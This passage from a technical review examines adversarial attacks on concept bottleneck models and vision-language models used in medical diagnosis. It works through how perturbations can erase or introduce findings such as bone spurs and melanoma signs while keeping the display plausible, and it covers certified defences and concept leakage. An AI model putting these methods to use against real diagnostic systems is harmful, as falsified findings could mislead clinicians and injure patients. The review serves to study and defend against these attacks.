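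| Introduction | False concepts added, relative to the original number | Birds | 8% | 33% | 30% |
| Confounding | Overlap of concepts before and after (1 = identical) | Digits | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Confounding | Overlap of concepts before and after (1 = identical) | Birds | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Confounding | Average change in concept score | Knees | 0.21 | 0.57 | 1.06 |

An attacker who picks one finding on a knee X-ray can change it drastically 62% of the time, which is enough to produce the false bone spur. Each erasure targets a single finding with its own perturbation, so the 62% does not mean that one altered X-ray shows six false findings out of ten. Confounding has to move all ten findings with one perturbation, and it moves each of them much less. In the joint model, the average change of 0.57 is about as large as the model's error without any attack.

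The control shows that a developer who tests only attacks on the label could miss this problem. But 0% is a weak baseline, because nothing in a label attack pushes a finding further than is needed to change the grade, and the paper does not report how often this attack changed the grade. The same kind of attack did disturb the bird concepts in the longer confounding runs, where the overlap fell to 0.51.

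Sinha and colleagues conclude that joint training makes concepts easier to attack than sequential training. They attribute this to the way joint training tends to tie concept scores to the label through spurious correlations. Their erasure results support the conclusion on all three datasets, although the gap on knees is only 8 points and results varied by 3 to 5 points between training runs. The gap for introduction on birds is within that variation.

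The results of the confounding attack on the knee data contradict the claim. The attack shifted the sequential model's findings by 1.06 on average, nearly twice that model's typical error, and the joint model's by 0.57. The finding that moved least shifted by 0.35 in the sequential model and 0.13 in the joint one. The paper does not discuss this reversal. The joint model's grade may react more strongly to its concept scores, which would force the attack to stop sooner, but no experiment in the paper tests this. For the medical data, the better training method therefore depends on whether the attacker wants to falsify one finding or all of them.

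The perturbation sizes are another weak point. If the knee budget of 10 is in grey levels, the settings are at least consistent, because 1,000 steps of 0.0001 can move a pixel by up to 0.1, or about 25 grey levels. Raising the budget to 15 and 20 increased erasure in the joint model from 62% to 71% and 74%. The bird settings cannot be right as stated. The same 1,000 steps cannot reach a budget of 0.2, so a larger budget should make no difference, yet erasure rose from 65% at 0.2 to 99% at 0.4. The experiments show that an attacker can falsify concepts, but they don't reliably show how faint the perturbation can be.

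In *Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning*, Peng, Ye and colleagues (2025) later measured how much the fixed label restricts the attacker. They attacked models that, like concept bottleneck models, predict concepts first, but then choose the class whose known concepts match best. The images showed animals, birds and scenes. With the label held fixed, one model's concept error on the animal images rose from 1.60 to 2.21 after five attack steps and was 2.20 after ten. Peng and colleagues explain that the label constraint limits how far the concepts can move.

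Without the constraint, a second model's error kept growing, from 2.38 to 3.59 after five steps and 3.91 after ten. Across the three datasets, its error on unfamiliar classes grew to between 1.6 and 1.9 times its original size (the paper's text gives three to four times, which does not match its own figures). The label therefore offers the concepts some protection, but only against large changes.

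Neither team compared its models with an ordinary network, which has no concept scores to falsify. Their results therefore show that a CBM can fail in an additional way, but they do not show that its diagnosis is easier to change. Zhang and colleagues did make the comparison, and found CBMs less robust than ordinary networks against attacks in concept space.

### The shortest shift to a different diagnosis

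Sridhar asks how far the concept scores must move before the label changes. If the label predictor is linear, a short formula gives the answer. Let $w$ be the difference between the weights of the two competing labels and $m$ the margin between them. Only movement along $w$ affects the margin, so any sideways movement would make the shift longer without bringing the label closer to changing. The shortest shift to the boundary and its length are:

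$$\delta_c = -\frac{m}{\|w\|^2}\, w, \qquad \|\delta_c\| = \frac{m}{\|w\|}$$

In the melanoma example, $w = (2,\ 1.5,\ 1)$, so $\|w\|^2 = 4 + 2.25 + 1 = 7.25$ and $\|w\| \approx 2.69$. With a margin of 0.75, the shortest shift has a length of 0.75 / 2.69, or about 0.28:

$$\delta_c = -\frac{0.75}{7.25}\,(2,\ 1.5,\ 1) \approx (-0.21,\ -0.16,\ -0.10)$$

The scores for border, asymmetry and veil fall from 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 to about 0.59, 0.54 and 0.50. At that point the margin is zero, and any further step in the same direction changes the prediction from melanoma to benign. The largest change in any score is only about 0.21, so a dermatologist reading the scores would see almost the same findings, only a little weaker.

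If the software shows only "present" or "absent", it marks the veil as absent, because the exact score is 0.497, just below 0.5. The attacker can avoid this by moving the scores to 0.58, 0.54 and 0.51. The margin is then −0.02, so the model predicts benign while all three signs of melanoma are still marked as present. This shift has a length of 0.29, barely more than the minimum.

The example also shows a limit of the attack, in that the attacker has to choose between a small change and a convincing one. In Sridhar's story of the melanoma patient, the attacker suppresses the suspicious findings so that a benign diagnosis looks plausible. The shortest shift leaves three warning signs next to the word "benign", which an attentive dermatologist might question. Lowering all three scores to 0.2 would make the display consistent, but that shift has a length of 0.88, about three times as long as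 the shortest one.

With more than two labels, the formula still gives the distance to each competing label, and the shortest distance is the size of the smallest shift that causes an error. Sridhar also offers a version that steers the model to one chosen label by making that label beat every other label by the same tiny amount. The losing labels don't need to be tied, so this version can produce a longer shift than necessary, although Sridhar calls it optimal.

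Sridhar tested the attack on 15 of the 200 bird species, using 312 concepts and a linear label predictor. The undefended model classified 72.2% of the test images correctly, and the average shift needed to change its label had a length of 0.46. Spread evenly over 312 concepts, that is about 0.026 per concept, far too little for a reader to notice. A long list of concepts therefore lets an attacker make a smaller change to each one. The same total shift, spread evenly over ten findings in a medical model, would change each finding more. Sridhar leaves medical concepts to future work. The paper's defence is a training penalty meant to increase the shift needed to change a label.

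### The attacker still needs an image

The 0.46 is a distance between two lists of scores, and Sridhar's formula computes it without altering any image. Someone who tampers with an X-ray or a photograph controls only the pixels. Unless the attacker can also change the scores in the software between the two stages, the attack works only if some image makes the concept predictor output the desired scores.

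Sridhar links the two with a bound. Suppose that the concept scores can never change by more than $L$ times the change in the image, with both changes measured as lengths. Then the perturbation $\delta_x$ that produces a concept shift $\delta_c$ must satisfy:

$$\|\delta_x\| \ge \frac{\|\delta_c\|}{L}$$

If $L$ were 10, the melanoma attack would need an image change with a length of at least 0.028. A defender can use this bound to guarantee a minimum level of difficulty, but a change of that size may not be enough for the attack to succeed, and there may be no image that produces the desired scores.

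There is a better reason to expect that a suitable image exists. For small changes, the slopes of the concept scores, $J_g$, give an approximate set of equations:

$$J_g(x)\,\delta_x \approx \delta_c$$

The knee model computes ten scores from 262,144 pixels, so an attacker who wants a particular set of scores has ten equations in 262,144 unknowns. Unless some scores always move together, these equations have infinitely many solutions, and the attacker can choose the one that changes the image least. The size of that change depends on how strongly the concept scores respond to changes in the pixels, which is the first of the two factors in Rasheed and colleagues' chain-rule argument. If the scores respond weakly, the attacker has to make a larger and more visible change. The same is true if the model reads two concepts from the same features. For example, if it judges asymmetry mainly from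 the border, lowering one score while keeping the other will be difficult.

Sinha and colleagues have stronger evidence because they perturbed the pixels and measured the resulting scores. Sridhar illustrates two attacks on bird photographs, one using PGD with a budget of 0.1 and the other using noise with a budget of 0.4. If the pixels run from 0 to 1, those budgets are about 26 and 102 grey levels, which are clearly visible changes. Two examples are also too few to show how often an image exists that produces the shortest shift.

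In their chest X-ray attack, Rafferty and colleagues avoid the problem by altering the findings first and then generating an X-ray to match. They swapped one sign of a disease for another, and they also added findings of a second disease, such as signs of infection in a patient with fluid around the lung. The classifiers failed on an average of 88% of the images with a second disease, but the test was strict because a classifier passed only if its top two answers were the two diseases.

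This method needs no access to the classifier and could help an attacker who wants to submit a fabricated image. It does not replace a perturbation for an attacker who needs to alter an existing scan unnoticed.

### When a vision-language model supplies the concepts

In post-hoc and label-free CBMs, the model that replaces human annotation is often CLIP, a general image-text model from OpenAI, or its biomedical counterpart BiomedCLIP, as *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes. CLIP and BiomedCLIP both contain an image encoder $\phi$ and a text encoder $\psi$, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers. The score for a concept is the similarity between the image and a phrase $t_j$, such as "irregular border":

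$$s_j(x) = \frac{\phi(x)\cdot\psi(t_j)}{\|\phi(x)\|\,\|\psi(t_j)\|}$$

An attacker can use the gradient of the score to alter the pixels so that any chosen phrase fits the image better or worse, without changing the phrase itself. Anyone can download CLIP and BiomedCLIP, so an attacker may have white-box access to the part that scores the concepts even if the hospital keeps the rest of its system secret. Baniecki and Biecek's argument that human labels protect a CBM's concepts does not apply here, because no human labelled these concepts.

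Ordinary CLIP is extremely vulnerable to adversarial attacks. In *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it on 15 datasets, mostly of everyday images, by having it choose which of several phrases best fitted each image. A PGD attack with a budget of only 1/255 reduced average accuracy from 64.9% to 7.2%. On the one medical dataset, which consists of lymph node tissue samples, accuracy fell from 52.3%, hardly better than guessing between two answers, to 0.08%.

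Dong and colleagues also attacked medical versions of CLIP that scored chest X-rays from three collections for named diseases and findings. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that an image with the finding gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Depending on the model, the AUC fell from 0.85–0.88 to 0.68–0.72 on CheXpert, and from 0.60–0.64 to 0.48–0.56 on PadChest, the hardest collection. All six models had already been trained to resist attacks. The paper gives no figures for undefended medical models, which would probably do worse.

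Medical concept scores from such models are often poor even without an attack. *An Explainable Biomedical Foundation Model via Large-Scale Concept-Enhanced Vision-Language Pre-training* (2025) includes a comparison in which BiomedCLIP detected medical concepts with an average AUC of 0.59 over five datasets and 0.52, close to chance, on the worst one. A clinician who sees a false finding from a model like this could not tell whether someone had tampered with the image or the model had made an ordinary mistake.

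Larger vision-language models, which describe an image in words, have similar problems. According to *SafeMed-R1* (2025), models with ordinary medical fine-tuning dropped to about 25% accuracy under PGD. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports misdiagnoses on a set of 100 chest X-rays, using a prompt that asked for both findings and a diagnosis. The attack in *When Background Matters* (2026) transfers to models whose internals the attacker cannot see, with success rates of 0.80 against BioMedLlama-Vision, a medical model, 0.47 against GPT-5 and 0.46 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced the two commercial ones. None of these systems is a CBM, but a system that used one of them to list the findings in an image, then fed the list to a label predictor, would inherit the weakness.

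An attacker can also change CLIP's explanation without changing its answer. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) shows this for heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that supposedly led to a prediction. Sinha and colleagues found the same kind of failure in concept scores.

A label-free CBM usually uses CLIP only during training, to help fit a matrix that converts another image network's features into concept scores. Only that network and the matrix process new images. These models therefore do not automatically inherit CLIP's fragility and need to be tested separately. *Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis* (Hu, Lai and colleagues, 2025) tests label-free CBMs with PGD on four kinds of medical images. The figures below are for a budget of 10/255. The last column gives the length of the change in the concept-score vector divided by the length of the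 original vector.

| Medical images | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy under attack | Change in concept scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 93.6% | 88.7% | 40% |
| CT scans for Covid-19 | 79.8% | 65.1% | 72% |
| Blood cells | 95.0% | 75.6% | 69% |
| Retinal scans | 97.5% | 90.6% | 41% |

On skin lesions, accuracy fell by only 5 points under attack, but the concept scores moved by 40% of their original length. Accuracy also doesn't show which patients the model gets wrong. On the CT scans, the model found 80% of positive cases before the attack and 58% during it, but it got better at recognising negative ones. For patients who need treatment, an attack that causes missed cases is more dangerous than one that causes false alarms.

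These are the most relevant results for medical CBMs without annotated concepts, but they probably understate the danger. It is surprising that an undefended network kept 89% accuracy at 10/255 when ordinary CLIP lost nearly all of its accuracy at a tenth of that budget. Hu and colleagues ran PGD for only ten steps, and a longer or better-directed attack might do much more damage. They also report the ordinary network's accuracy only on clean images, so their experiment doesn't show whether the concept layer made the diagnosis easier or harder to attack.

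## The view that robustness depends on what is perturbed and measured

Rasheed and colleagues counted wrong labels, while Sinha and colleagues counted falsified concepts, so their results may not conflict. Zhang and colleagues tested how much a bottleneck's effect depends on such choices by comparing a CBM with an ordinary network, but they used generated pictures of birds and everyday objects rather than medical images.

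### Changing a picture through its generator

An image generator is a network that turns a list of random numbers, called the latent code, into a picture. Zhang and colleagues took a pretrained generator and inserted a small network halfway through it. This network translates the unfinished picture into scores for named concepts and then back again, so that the generator can finish the picture. If $z$ is the latent code, $G_1$ and $G_2$ the two halves of the generator, and $E$ and $D$ the two translation steps, then:

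$$c = E(G_1(z)), \qquad x = G_2(D(c))$$

A geometric perturbation adds random noise to $z$, which can alter many features of the image at once. A semantic perturbation flips randomly chosen concepts in $c$. The generator represents each concept with two numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a flip swaps them. In both cases the classifier receives a newly generated image, which may look quite different from the original.

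The bird generator has 15 concepts. The everyday objects come from RIVAL-10, a dataset with ten broad classes and 18 attributes. Both classifiers use the same image network, ResNet-50, and the CBM is built post hoc on its frozen features. The team kept only pictures on which the two classifiers agreed and treated the shared answer as correct. Both models therefore start at 100% accuracy, even if some of the shared answers are wrong.

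They report three measures. Let $h$ be either classifier, $g$ the CBM's concept predictor, $C_i$ a small classifier that reads the state of concept $i$ inside the generator, and a tilde the perturbed version:

$$\mathrm{PFR} = P\big(h(\tilde{x}) \ne h(x)\big), \qquad \mathrm{CFR} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[C_i(\tilde{c}) \ne C_i(c)\big]\Big], \qquad \mathrm{DFS} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert g(\tilde{x}) - g(x)\big\rVert$$

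The prediction flip rate (PFR) is the share of images whose label changes. The concept flip rate (CFR) is the average number of concepts that change inside the generator. Decision function sensitivity (DFS) is the average length of the change in the CBM's own concept scores. Of the three, only DFS covers what a clinician would see on screen.

These are the results for birds:

| Perturbation | Concepts changed (CFR) | Labels changed, ordinary network | Labels changed, CBM | Change in CBM scores (DFS) |
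|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent noise, 0.05 | 0.40 | 27.1% | 31.4% | 1.28 |
| Latent noise, 0.1 | 0.79 | 42.2% | 46.6% | 1.59 |
| Latent noise, 0.3 | 2.14 | 74.6% | 76.6% | 3.26 |
| Latent noise, 0.5 | 3.15 | 86.3% | 87.8% | 4.08 |
| Latent noise, 0.8 | 4.10 | 92.6% | 93.2% | 4.84 |
| 1 concept flipped | 1 | 42.7% | 45.0% | 1.87 |
| 2 concepts flipped | 2 | 58.4% | 60.9% | 2.57 |
| 5 concepts flipped | 5 | 77.7% | 80.1% | 3.61 |
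| 10 concepts flipped | 10 | 90.0% | 90.4% | 4.46 |

The CBM changes its label more often in every row, but by at most about 4 points. Zhang and colleagues tested each difference on five random subsets of 200 pictures. After they corrected for running nine tests, only the difference at five concept flips remained statistically significant. The consistent direction suggests a small real disadvantage on these pictures. The test can't show more than that, because the subsets overlap and all the results come from one pair of trained models. On the everyday objects, neither model changed more than 1% of its labels until ten concepts were flipped, when both changed about 6%.

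The number of changed concepts is a poor predictor of how many labels change. Latent noise of 0.5 changes about three concepts but alters more labels than flipping five concepts does. DFS tracks label changes much more closely, which is unsurprising because the CBM computes its label from the concept scores.

The paper defines the noise levels in the table as the total length of the change to the latent code, but they are probably levels per coordinate. In a separate bird test, noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 in every coordinate changed 39% of the ordinary network's labels, close to the 42% at "0.1" in the table. A latent code usually has hundreds of coordinates, so the total length of that noise would be many times 0.1.

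### Whether a flip changes the named feature

A single flip changes more than 40% of the labels, although altering one feature would rarely turn a bird into another species. One likely reason is that the flip often fails to change the named concept and alters something else. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) introduced the kind of generator that Zhang and colleagues use and tested it on birds with ten concepts. When the swap was applied to latent codes whose pictures lacked a concept, a separate classifier found the concept in only 10.5% of the new pictures. A slower method, which searches for a suitable change to each picture, reached 65.1%, but Zhang and colleagues used the swap.

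If their own generator behaves similarly, most of the "semantic" perturbations on birds are not really semantic. Much of their account depends on the distinction between changing an image at random and changing a concept, and this would make that distinction less clear.

Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025), in *SUB*, tested CBMs on generated images of birds with one substituted feature, such as a Blue Jay with a yellow crown. They generated 500 images for each combination, used software to check for the new feature, and kept at most 50. Human raters then checked samples and removed unreliable combinations. The CBMs often predicted the concepts usual for the species instead of the one in the image. A CBM can therefore keep its label steady by missing a real change, which would be dangerous in medicine.

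### A guarantee from noisy copies

Because random perturbations rarely find the worst case, Zhang and colleagues also used randomized smoothing, which gives a guarantee. The method makes many noisy copies of an input, classifies each one and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can then move the input without changing that answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the most common answer has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, the answer can't change within a distance of:

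$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of the bell curve. With $\sigma = 0.10$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ is 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ is −1.28, so the certified radius $R$ is 0.05 × 2.56, or about 0.13.

The proof imagines the classifier that would lose votes fastest while still fitting the observed probabilities. With two classes, this worst-case classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attack. An attack of length $d$ reduces the winner's share to:

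$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\Big)$$

In the example, an attack of length 0.05 reduces the share from 0.90 to 0.78, and one of length 0.128 reduces it to 0.50. For any real classifier with the same starting probabilities, an attack must be at least 0.128 long to change the answer. With more than two classes, the runner-up's probability matters too. As *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains, the full formula can certify an answer that wins less than half of the votes, while a common shortcut that uses only $p_A$ cannot.

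The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, not the original one. It also depends on sampling, because nobody can compute the two probabilities exactly for a neural network. Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 noisy copies per picture and 95% confidence, and the classifier abstained when the vote was too close.

They applied the noise to the latent code, so the radius is a distance between codes. When the noise is applied to the pixels, the radius describes a visible change to the image. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a radius of 1.0 allows a change of 8 grey levels in each of 1,000 pixels. A latent radius of 0.13 cannot be converted to pixel changes in this way, so it does not show how faint a change to an X-ray could be.

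On birds with $\sigma$ at 0.10, the ordinary network kept the reference label for 81.7% of pictures and had an average certified radius of 0.103, compared with 77.2% and 0.092 for the CBM. The ordinary network had the larger radius at all four noise levels and kept more labels at all but the lowest. On everyday objects, both models had a radius of 0.246, close to the test's maximum of about 2.5 times $\sigma$. The radius is capped because even a unanimous vote of 1,000 noisy copies shows only that the winning label's true share is above roughly 0.993.

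Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) show in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that raising the share of noisy copies classified correctly from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image increases the average certified radius as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. They also construct two classifiers whose ranking by this metric reverses when the number of noisy copies goes from 50 to 100, and reverses again at 200.

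Zhang and colleagues' average is also biased because it leaves out pictures that the smoothed model gets wrong or abstains on. Counting those as zero lowers the average radii for the bird pictures at $\sigma = 0.10$ to about 0.084 for the ordinary network and 0.071 for the CBM. This increases the CBM's shortfall from 11% to 16%.

### Guarantees against flipped concepts

Concepts are either present or absent, so a concept certificate adds noise by flipping each concept independently with probability $\rho$ in every noisy copy. The certificate gives the number of concepts an attacker can flip without changing the majority answer. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) provides the method, which finds the worst classifier that fits the observed votes.

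Take two classes, a flip probability of 0.2 and an attacker who flips one concept. Before the attack, 80% of the noisy copies show that concept in its original state. Afterwards only 20% do. In the worst case, all the votes against the winner come from copies that show the concept flipped, because the attack makes those copies four times as common. Suppose the winner starts with 87.5% of the votes, made up of all 80 points from unflipped copies and 7.5 of the 20 points from flipped ones. After the attack its share is:

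$$0.2 + 0.8 \times \frac{0.075}{0.2} = 0.5$$

The winning label therefore needs more than 87.5% of the votes to be safe against a single concept flip. Hardly any bird picture can reach that, because at this setting an average copy has three of its 15 concepts flipped, and flipping only two changes about 60% of the labels.

The average certified radius on birds was close to zero, at 0.009 flips for the ordinary network and 0.002 for the CBM. Almost no prediction was guaranteed to survive even one flip, so the models can't be ranked by these figures. A prediction without a certificate may still survive a flip, and more than half survived one random flip.

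The share of labels kept can also mislead. With $\rho$ at 0.05, both smoothed models kept 100% of the bird labels. But with 15 concepts, 46% of the noisy copies have no flipped concepts, so they all vote for the original answer.

### When the perturbation is chosen to succeed

Zhang and colleagues also ran APGD, a version of the PGD gradient attack that adjusts its own step size. It searched for a small perturbation to either the latent code or the generator's concept numbers that would change the label. The table shows the share of bird predictions that the attack did not change.

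| What the attack changes | Strength | Ordinary network | CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent code | 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% |
| Latent code | 0.03 | 8.0% | 23.5% |
| Concept numbers | 0.01 | 72.0% | 60.5% |
| Concept numbers | 0.03 | 44.0% | 41.0% |

The CBM is more robust to attacks on the latent code and less robust to attacks on the concepts. These results are the team's main evidence that a bottleneck shifts a model's weak points instead of removing them. The latent-code result is fairly clear, but the concept result is weaker because the gap shrinks to 3 points at the higher strength and the paper reports no repeated runs. Zhang and colleagues call the attack a stress test, not a direct comparison, but they infer a trade-off from it.

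The latent-code result also complicates their account. The CBM's labels changed slightly more often than the ordinary network's under random noise in the latent code, but less often under a chosen perturbation in the same space. Both tests perturbed the latent code and measured label changes, so how the perturbation is chosen must matter too. Perhaps the CBM discards some directions that an attack would exploit but random noise mostly misses. Gradient masking is also possible, and a single gradient attack cannot rule it out.

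### Similar classes and longer concept lists

To study the effect of the task, Zhang and colleagues added ten classes to the everyday objects, either similar to the existing ones or unlike them. A language model chose the classes. The concepts stayed the same. The team ran the experiment with ResNet-50 and again with another image network, DenseNet-161. These are the shares of labels that changed under latent noise of 0.5:

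| Added classes | Image network | Ordinary network | CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 similar | ResNet-50 | 9.9% | 7.4% |
| 10 similar | DenseNet-161 | 9.1% | 12.2% |
| 10 dissimilar | ResNet-50 | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 10 dissimilar | DenseNet-161 | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Adding similar classes makes both kinds of model far less stable, and this effect is much larger than the difference between the two kinds. It does not hold for every perturbation. With ten concepts flipped, the DenseNet models changed 14% and 22% of their labels when the added classes were similar, but 36% and 38% when they were dissimilar.

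Zhang and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks are particularly useful when classes are similar. The ResNet-50 results and some of the certificates support this. With $\rho$ at 0.10, the CBM had the larger certified concept radius when the added classes were similar (0.91 against 0.83) and the smaller one when they were dissimilar (0.90 against 0.96). But with DenseNet-161, the result for similar classes reverses under latent noise. The bird results also count against the conclusion, since the 200 species are very similar to one another and the CBM did slightly worse on them.

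The evidence on the number of concepts is also mixed. The team extended the list for the original ten classes from 18 concepts to 27 and 36, again with a language model's help, and flipped ten of them:

| Concepts | Labels changed, ordinary network | Labels changed, CBM |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5.79% | 5.74% |
| 27 | 9.42% | 9.29% |
| 36 | 2.65% | 3.11% |

The gap at 27 concepts is 0.13 percentage points, which is too small to be meaningful because results varied by almost a full point between subsets. The gap at 36 is larger than the variation at that size but still under half a point. The large change in the ordinary network's results is much more striking, because that network has no concept layer and its task never changed. The longer lists must have changed the perturbation. Ten flips affect more than half of 18 concepts but only 28% of 36, and a generator with a different list may also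 draw a flip differently. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a larger vocabulary on the CBM from its effect on the test.

### How much of the disagreement this explains

This view reconciles the results of Rasheed and colleagues with those of Sinha and colleagues mostly by definition. To explain the apparent contradiction, a study would have to reproduce both results in one model and switch between them by changing the perturbation or the measure. Zhang and colleagues did not do this. They compared the two classifiers only on the label, and none of their attacks falsified the concepts while keeping the label fixed. Their "concept-space" attack adjusted the generator's controls to change the label, whereas Sinha and colleagues altered pixels to change the CBM's own concept scores.

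Zhang and colleagues also used different models, post-hoc CBMs on frozen networks, whereas both earlier teams trained networks to predict annotated concepts and attacked the pixels of real images. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other CBMs may behave differently and that their tests don't replace pixel attacks. The view that robustness depends on what is perturbed and measured also doesn't explain the reversal in Rasheed and colleagues' bird results. The ordinary network overtook the CBM after adversarial training, even though the attack and the measure stayed the same and only the training changed.

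The finding about similar classes is the part most worth carrying over to medicine, where competing diagnoses often share most of their findings. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* puts a number on the problem. Let $d_{\min}$ be the smallest number of findings in which any two diagnoses differ. A model that chooses the diagnosis with the closest pattern can then tolerate this many falsified findings:

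$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{d_{\min} - 1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

If two diagnoses differ in three findings, falsifying one of those findings leaves the pattern closer to the true diagnosis. If they differ in two, it leaves the pattern halfway between them, and if they differ in only one, it produces the other diagnosis exactly. The paper's datasets of digits, faces and traffic signs contain only combinations that keep the classes at least three attributes apart, but a hospital cannot choose its diagnoses to guarantee that separation.

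Even a distance of three may protect less than the formula suggests, because an attack on one attribute can also disturb others. This happened on the traffic signs, and the paper's explanation is that some attributes occur together, such as a diamond shape and the colour white. Bone spurs and joint-space narrowing also tend to occur together, so a perturbation aimed at one could shift the other.

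Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that, for knees, labels would change often between neighbouring grades and rarely between a healthy joint and a severely damaged one, with or without a bottleneck. They give little basis for predicting which model would do better on neighbouring grades, because the better model on similar classes depended on the image network.

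## Whether concept scores carry only what their names say

A bottleneck can filter out an attacker's pixel changes only if its scores respond to the named findings and little else. Scores often leak information about the diagnosis that the findings do not contain. A score may also depend on pixels far from where the finding would appear. Both problems weaken the argument that a CBM is hard to fool, and leakage makes it easier to change the diagnosis while every displayed finding stays the same.

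### A diagnosis hidden in the second decimal

Suppose a skin-lesion model has two concepts, irregular border and asymmetry. Half of the training images show melanomas and half show harmless moles, and both concepts are present in all of them. A label predictor that received the true concepts could only guess. But the concept predictor might produce these scores:

| Lesion | Border score | Asymmetry score | What the clinician sees |
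|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 0.93 | 0.90 | Both present |
| Harmless mole | 0.90 | 0.93 | Both present |

The label predictor now only has to check which score is higher. The margin $m = 200\,(c_{\text{border}} - c_{\text{asymmetry}})$ is 6 for a melanoma and −6 for a harmless mole, so the predictor is right every time, with 99.8% confidence. The example adapts one from *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022), in which a model tells cats from dogs by comparing its scores for "fur" and "tail".

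Joint training encourages such a code because the code barely raises the concept loss. With the usual loss for yes-or-no concepts, a present concept with score $s$ adds $-\ln s$. Two scores of 0.915 would add 0.1777 in total, and the scores in the table add 0.1779. Meanwhile, the label loss falls from 0.693, the value for a coin toss, to 0.002. The total loss therefore falls even when the concepts count as much as the label. At the concept weight of 0.01 that Koh and colleagues used for birds, much larger distortions would also lower the total loss.

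Hard scores, which are rounded to 0 or 1 before they reach the label predictor, remove this code. Both kinds of lesion then produce the pair (1, 1), and the label predictor again does no better than chance. With soft scores, an attacker can change the prediction from melanoma to harmless mole by lowering the border score and raising the asymmetry score by slightly more than 0.015 each, and the clinician still sees both findings marked as present.

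### How much leaks in real models

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found direct evidence of leakage on knee X-rays in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*. They trained models with only one of the ten findings in the bottleneck and compared each with a predictor given the true recorded value of the same finding. The table gives the typical error in the predicted grade.

| Source of the grade | One finding (range over the ten) | All ten findings |
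|---|---|---|
| True findings | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independently trained CBM | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential CBM | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Joint CBM | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |

In the most extreme case, predicting the grade from the true value of one finding gave an error of 0.80, while predicting it from the joint model's score for that finding gave 0.44. That single score carried nearly as much information about the grade as all ten scores of the full model. Margeloiu and colleagues consider the sequential models free of this problem because their errors are close to those of the true findings. Their figures still suggest a small leak, because the sequential model's score gave a lower error than the true value for nine of the ten findings, by up to 0.09.

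Training encourages leakage most strongly in a model with only one finding, so these figures do not show how much the full knee model leaks. Training encourages leakage less in the full model, because the ten true findings together predict the grade very well.

Sequential training can leak information because a soft score reflects how close an image is to the boundary between "present" and "absent", and that distance depends on the whole image. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). Their two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and they removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always absent. The label was whether the digit was odd or even. A second network that received only the two scores got 69% right, compared with the 50% possible from the true concept values.

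Missing concepts make the problem worse. In an artificial task by Mahinpei and colleagues, the label depended on three independent yes-or-no facts, but the model had concepts for only two. Those two facts alone allow an AUC of 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999 because its two scores also carried information about the third fact. If a medical model's concept list omits an important sign, its other concept scores could carry information about that sign in the same way.

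Hard scores leak less than soft ones, but they can still carry more information than a developer intends. Mahinpei and colleagues also labelled digit images with meaningless concepts, each recording which side of a random plane in pixel space the image fell on. With one such concept, a network correctly classified digits as odd or even 56% of the time from hard scores and 59% from soft scores. With 100 concepts, accuracy rose to 78% and 92%, respectively. Enough yes-or-no values describe an image fairly well even when each is meaningless, so a long list of concepts filters out less information than a short one.

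Leakage can also let a model predict the right label when its concepts are wrong. In bird experiments by Havasi and colleagues, a joint model with a low concept weight got every concept right for 0.1% of images but the species right for 82.1%. Their hard model got every concept right for 68.0% and the species right for 79.5%. Letting each concept prediction take the earlier ones into account raised these figures to 81.4% and 81.7%, recovering most of the species accuracy lost by using hard concepts.

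CBMs without annotated concepts seem to leak most. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a test on everyday photographs in which the concept labels were shuffled so that they no longer matched the images. If a model depends on the meaning of its concepts, its accuracy should then drop to chance. A hard CBM's accuracy fell to chance or close to it, but a label-free CBM stayed almost as accurate as before. Giving the label-free model the true concepts of each image sharply reduced its accuracy.

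### Whether a score depends on the right part of the image

Even a concept score with no leaked information about the diagnosis can be easy to attack if it depends on the wrong pixels. A score for an outer bone spur should depend on the pixels at the outer edge of the joint. If it also depends on the soft tissue or the film's margin, an attacker can change the score without altering the pixels that show the bone.

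Margeloiu and colleagues checked whether concept scores carry only what their names say by using saliency maps, which estimate how strongly each pixel affects a score. On bird photographs, the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg, in both joint and independent models. They warn that saliency methods may be poorly suited to this task. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports that bird models can predict a feature, such as bill length, when that part of the bird isn't visible.

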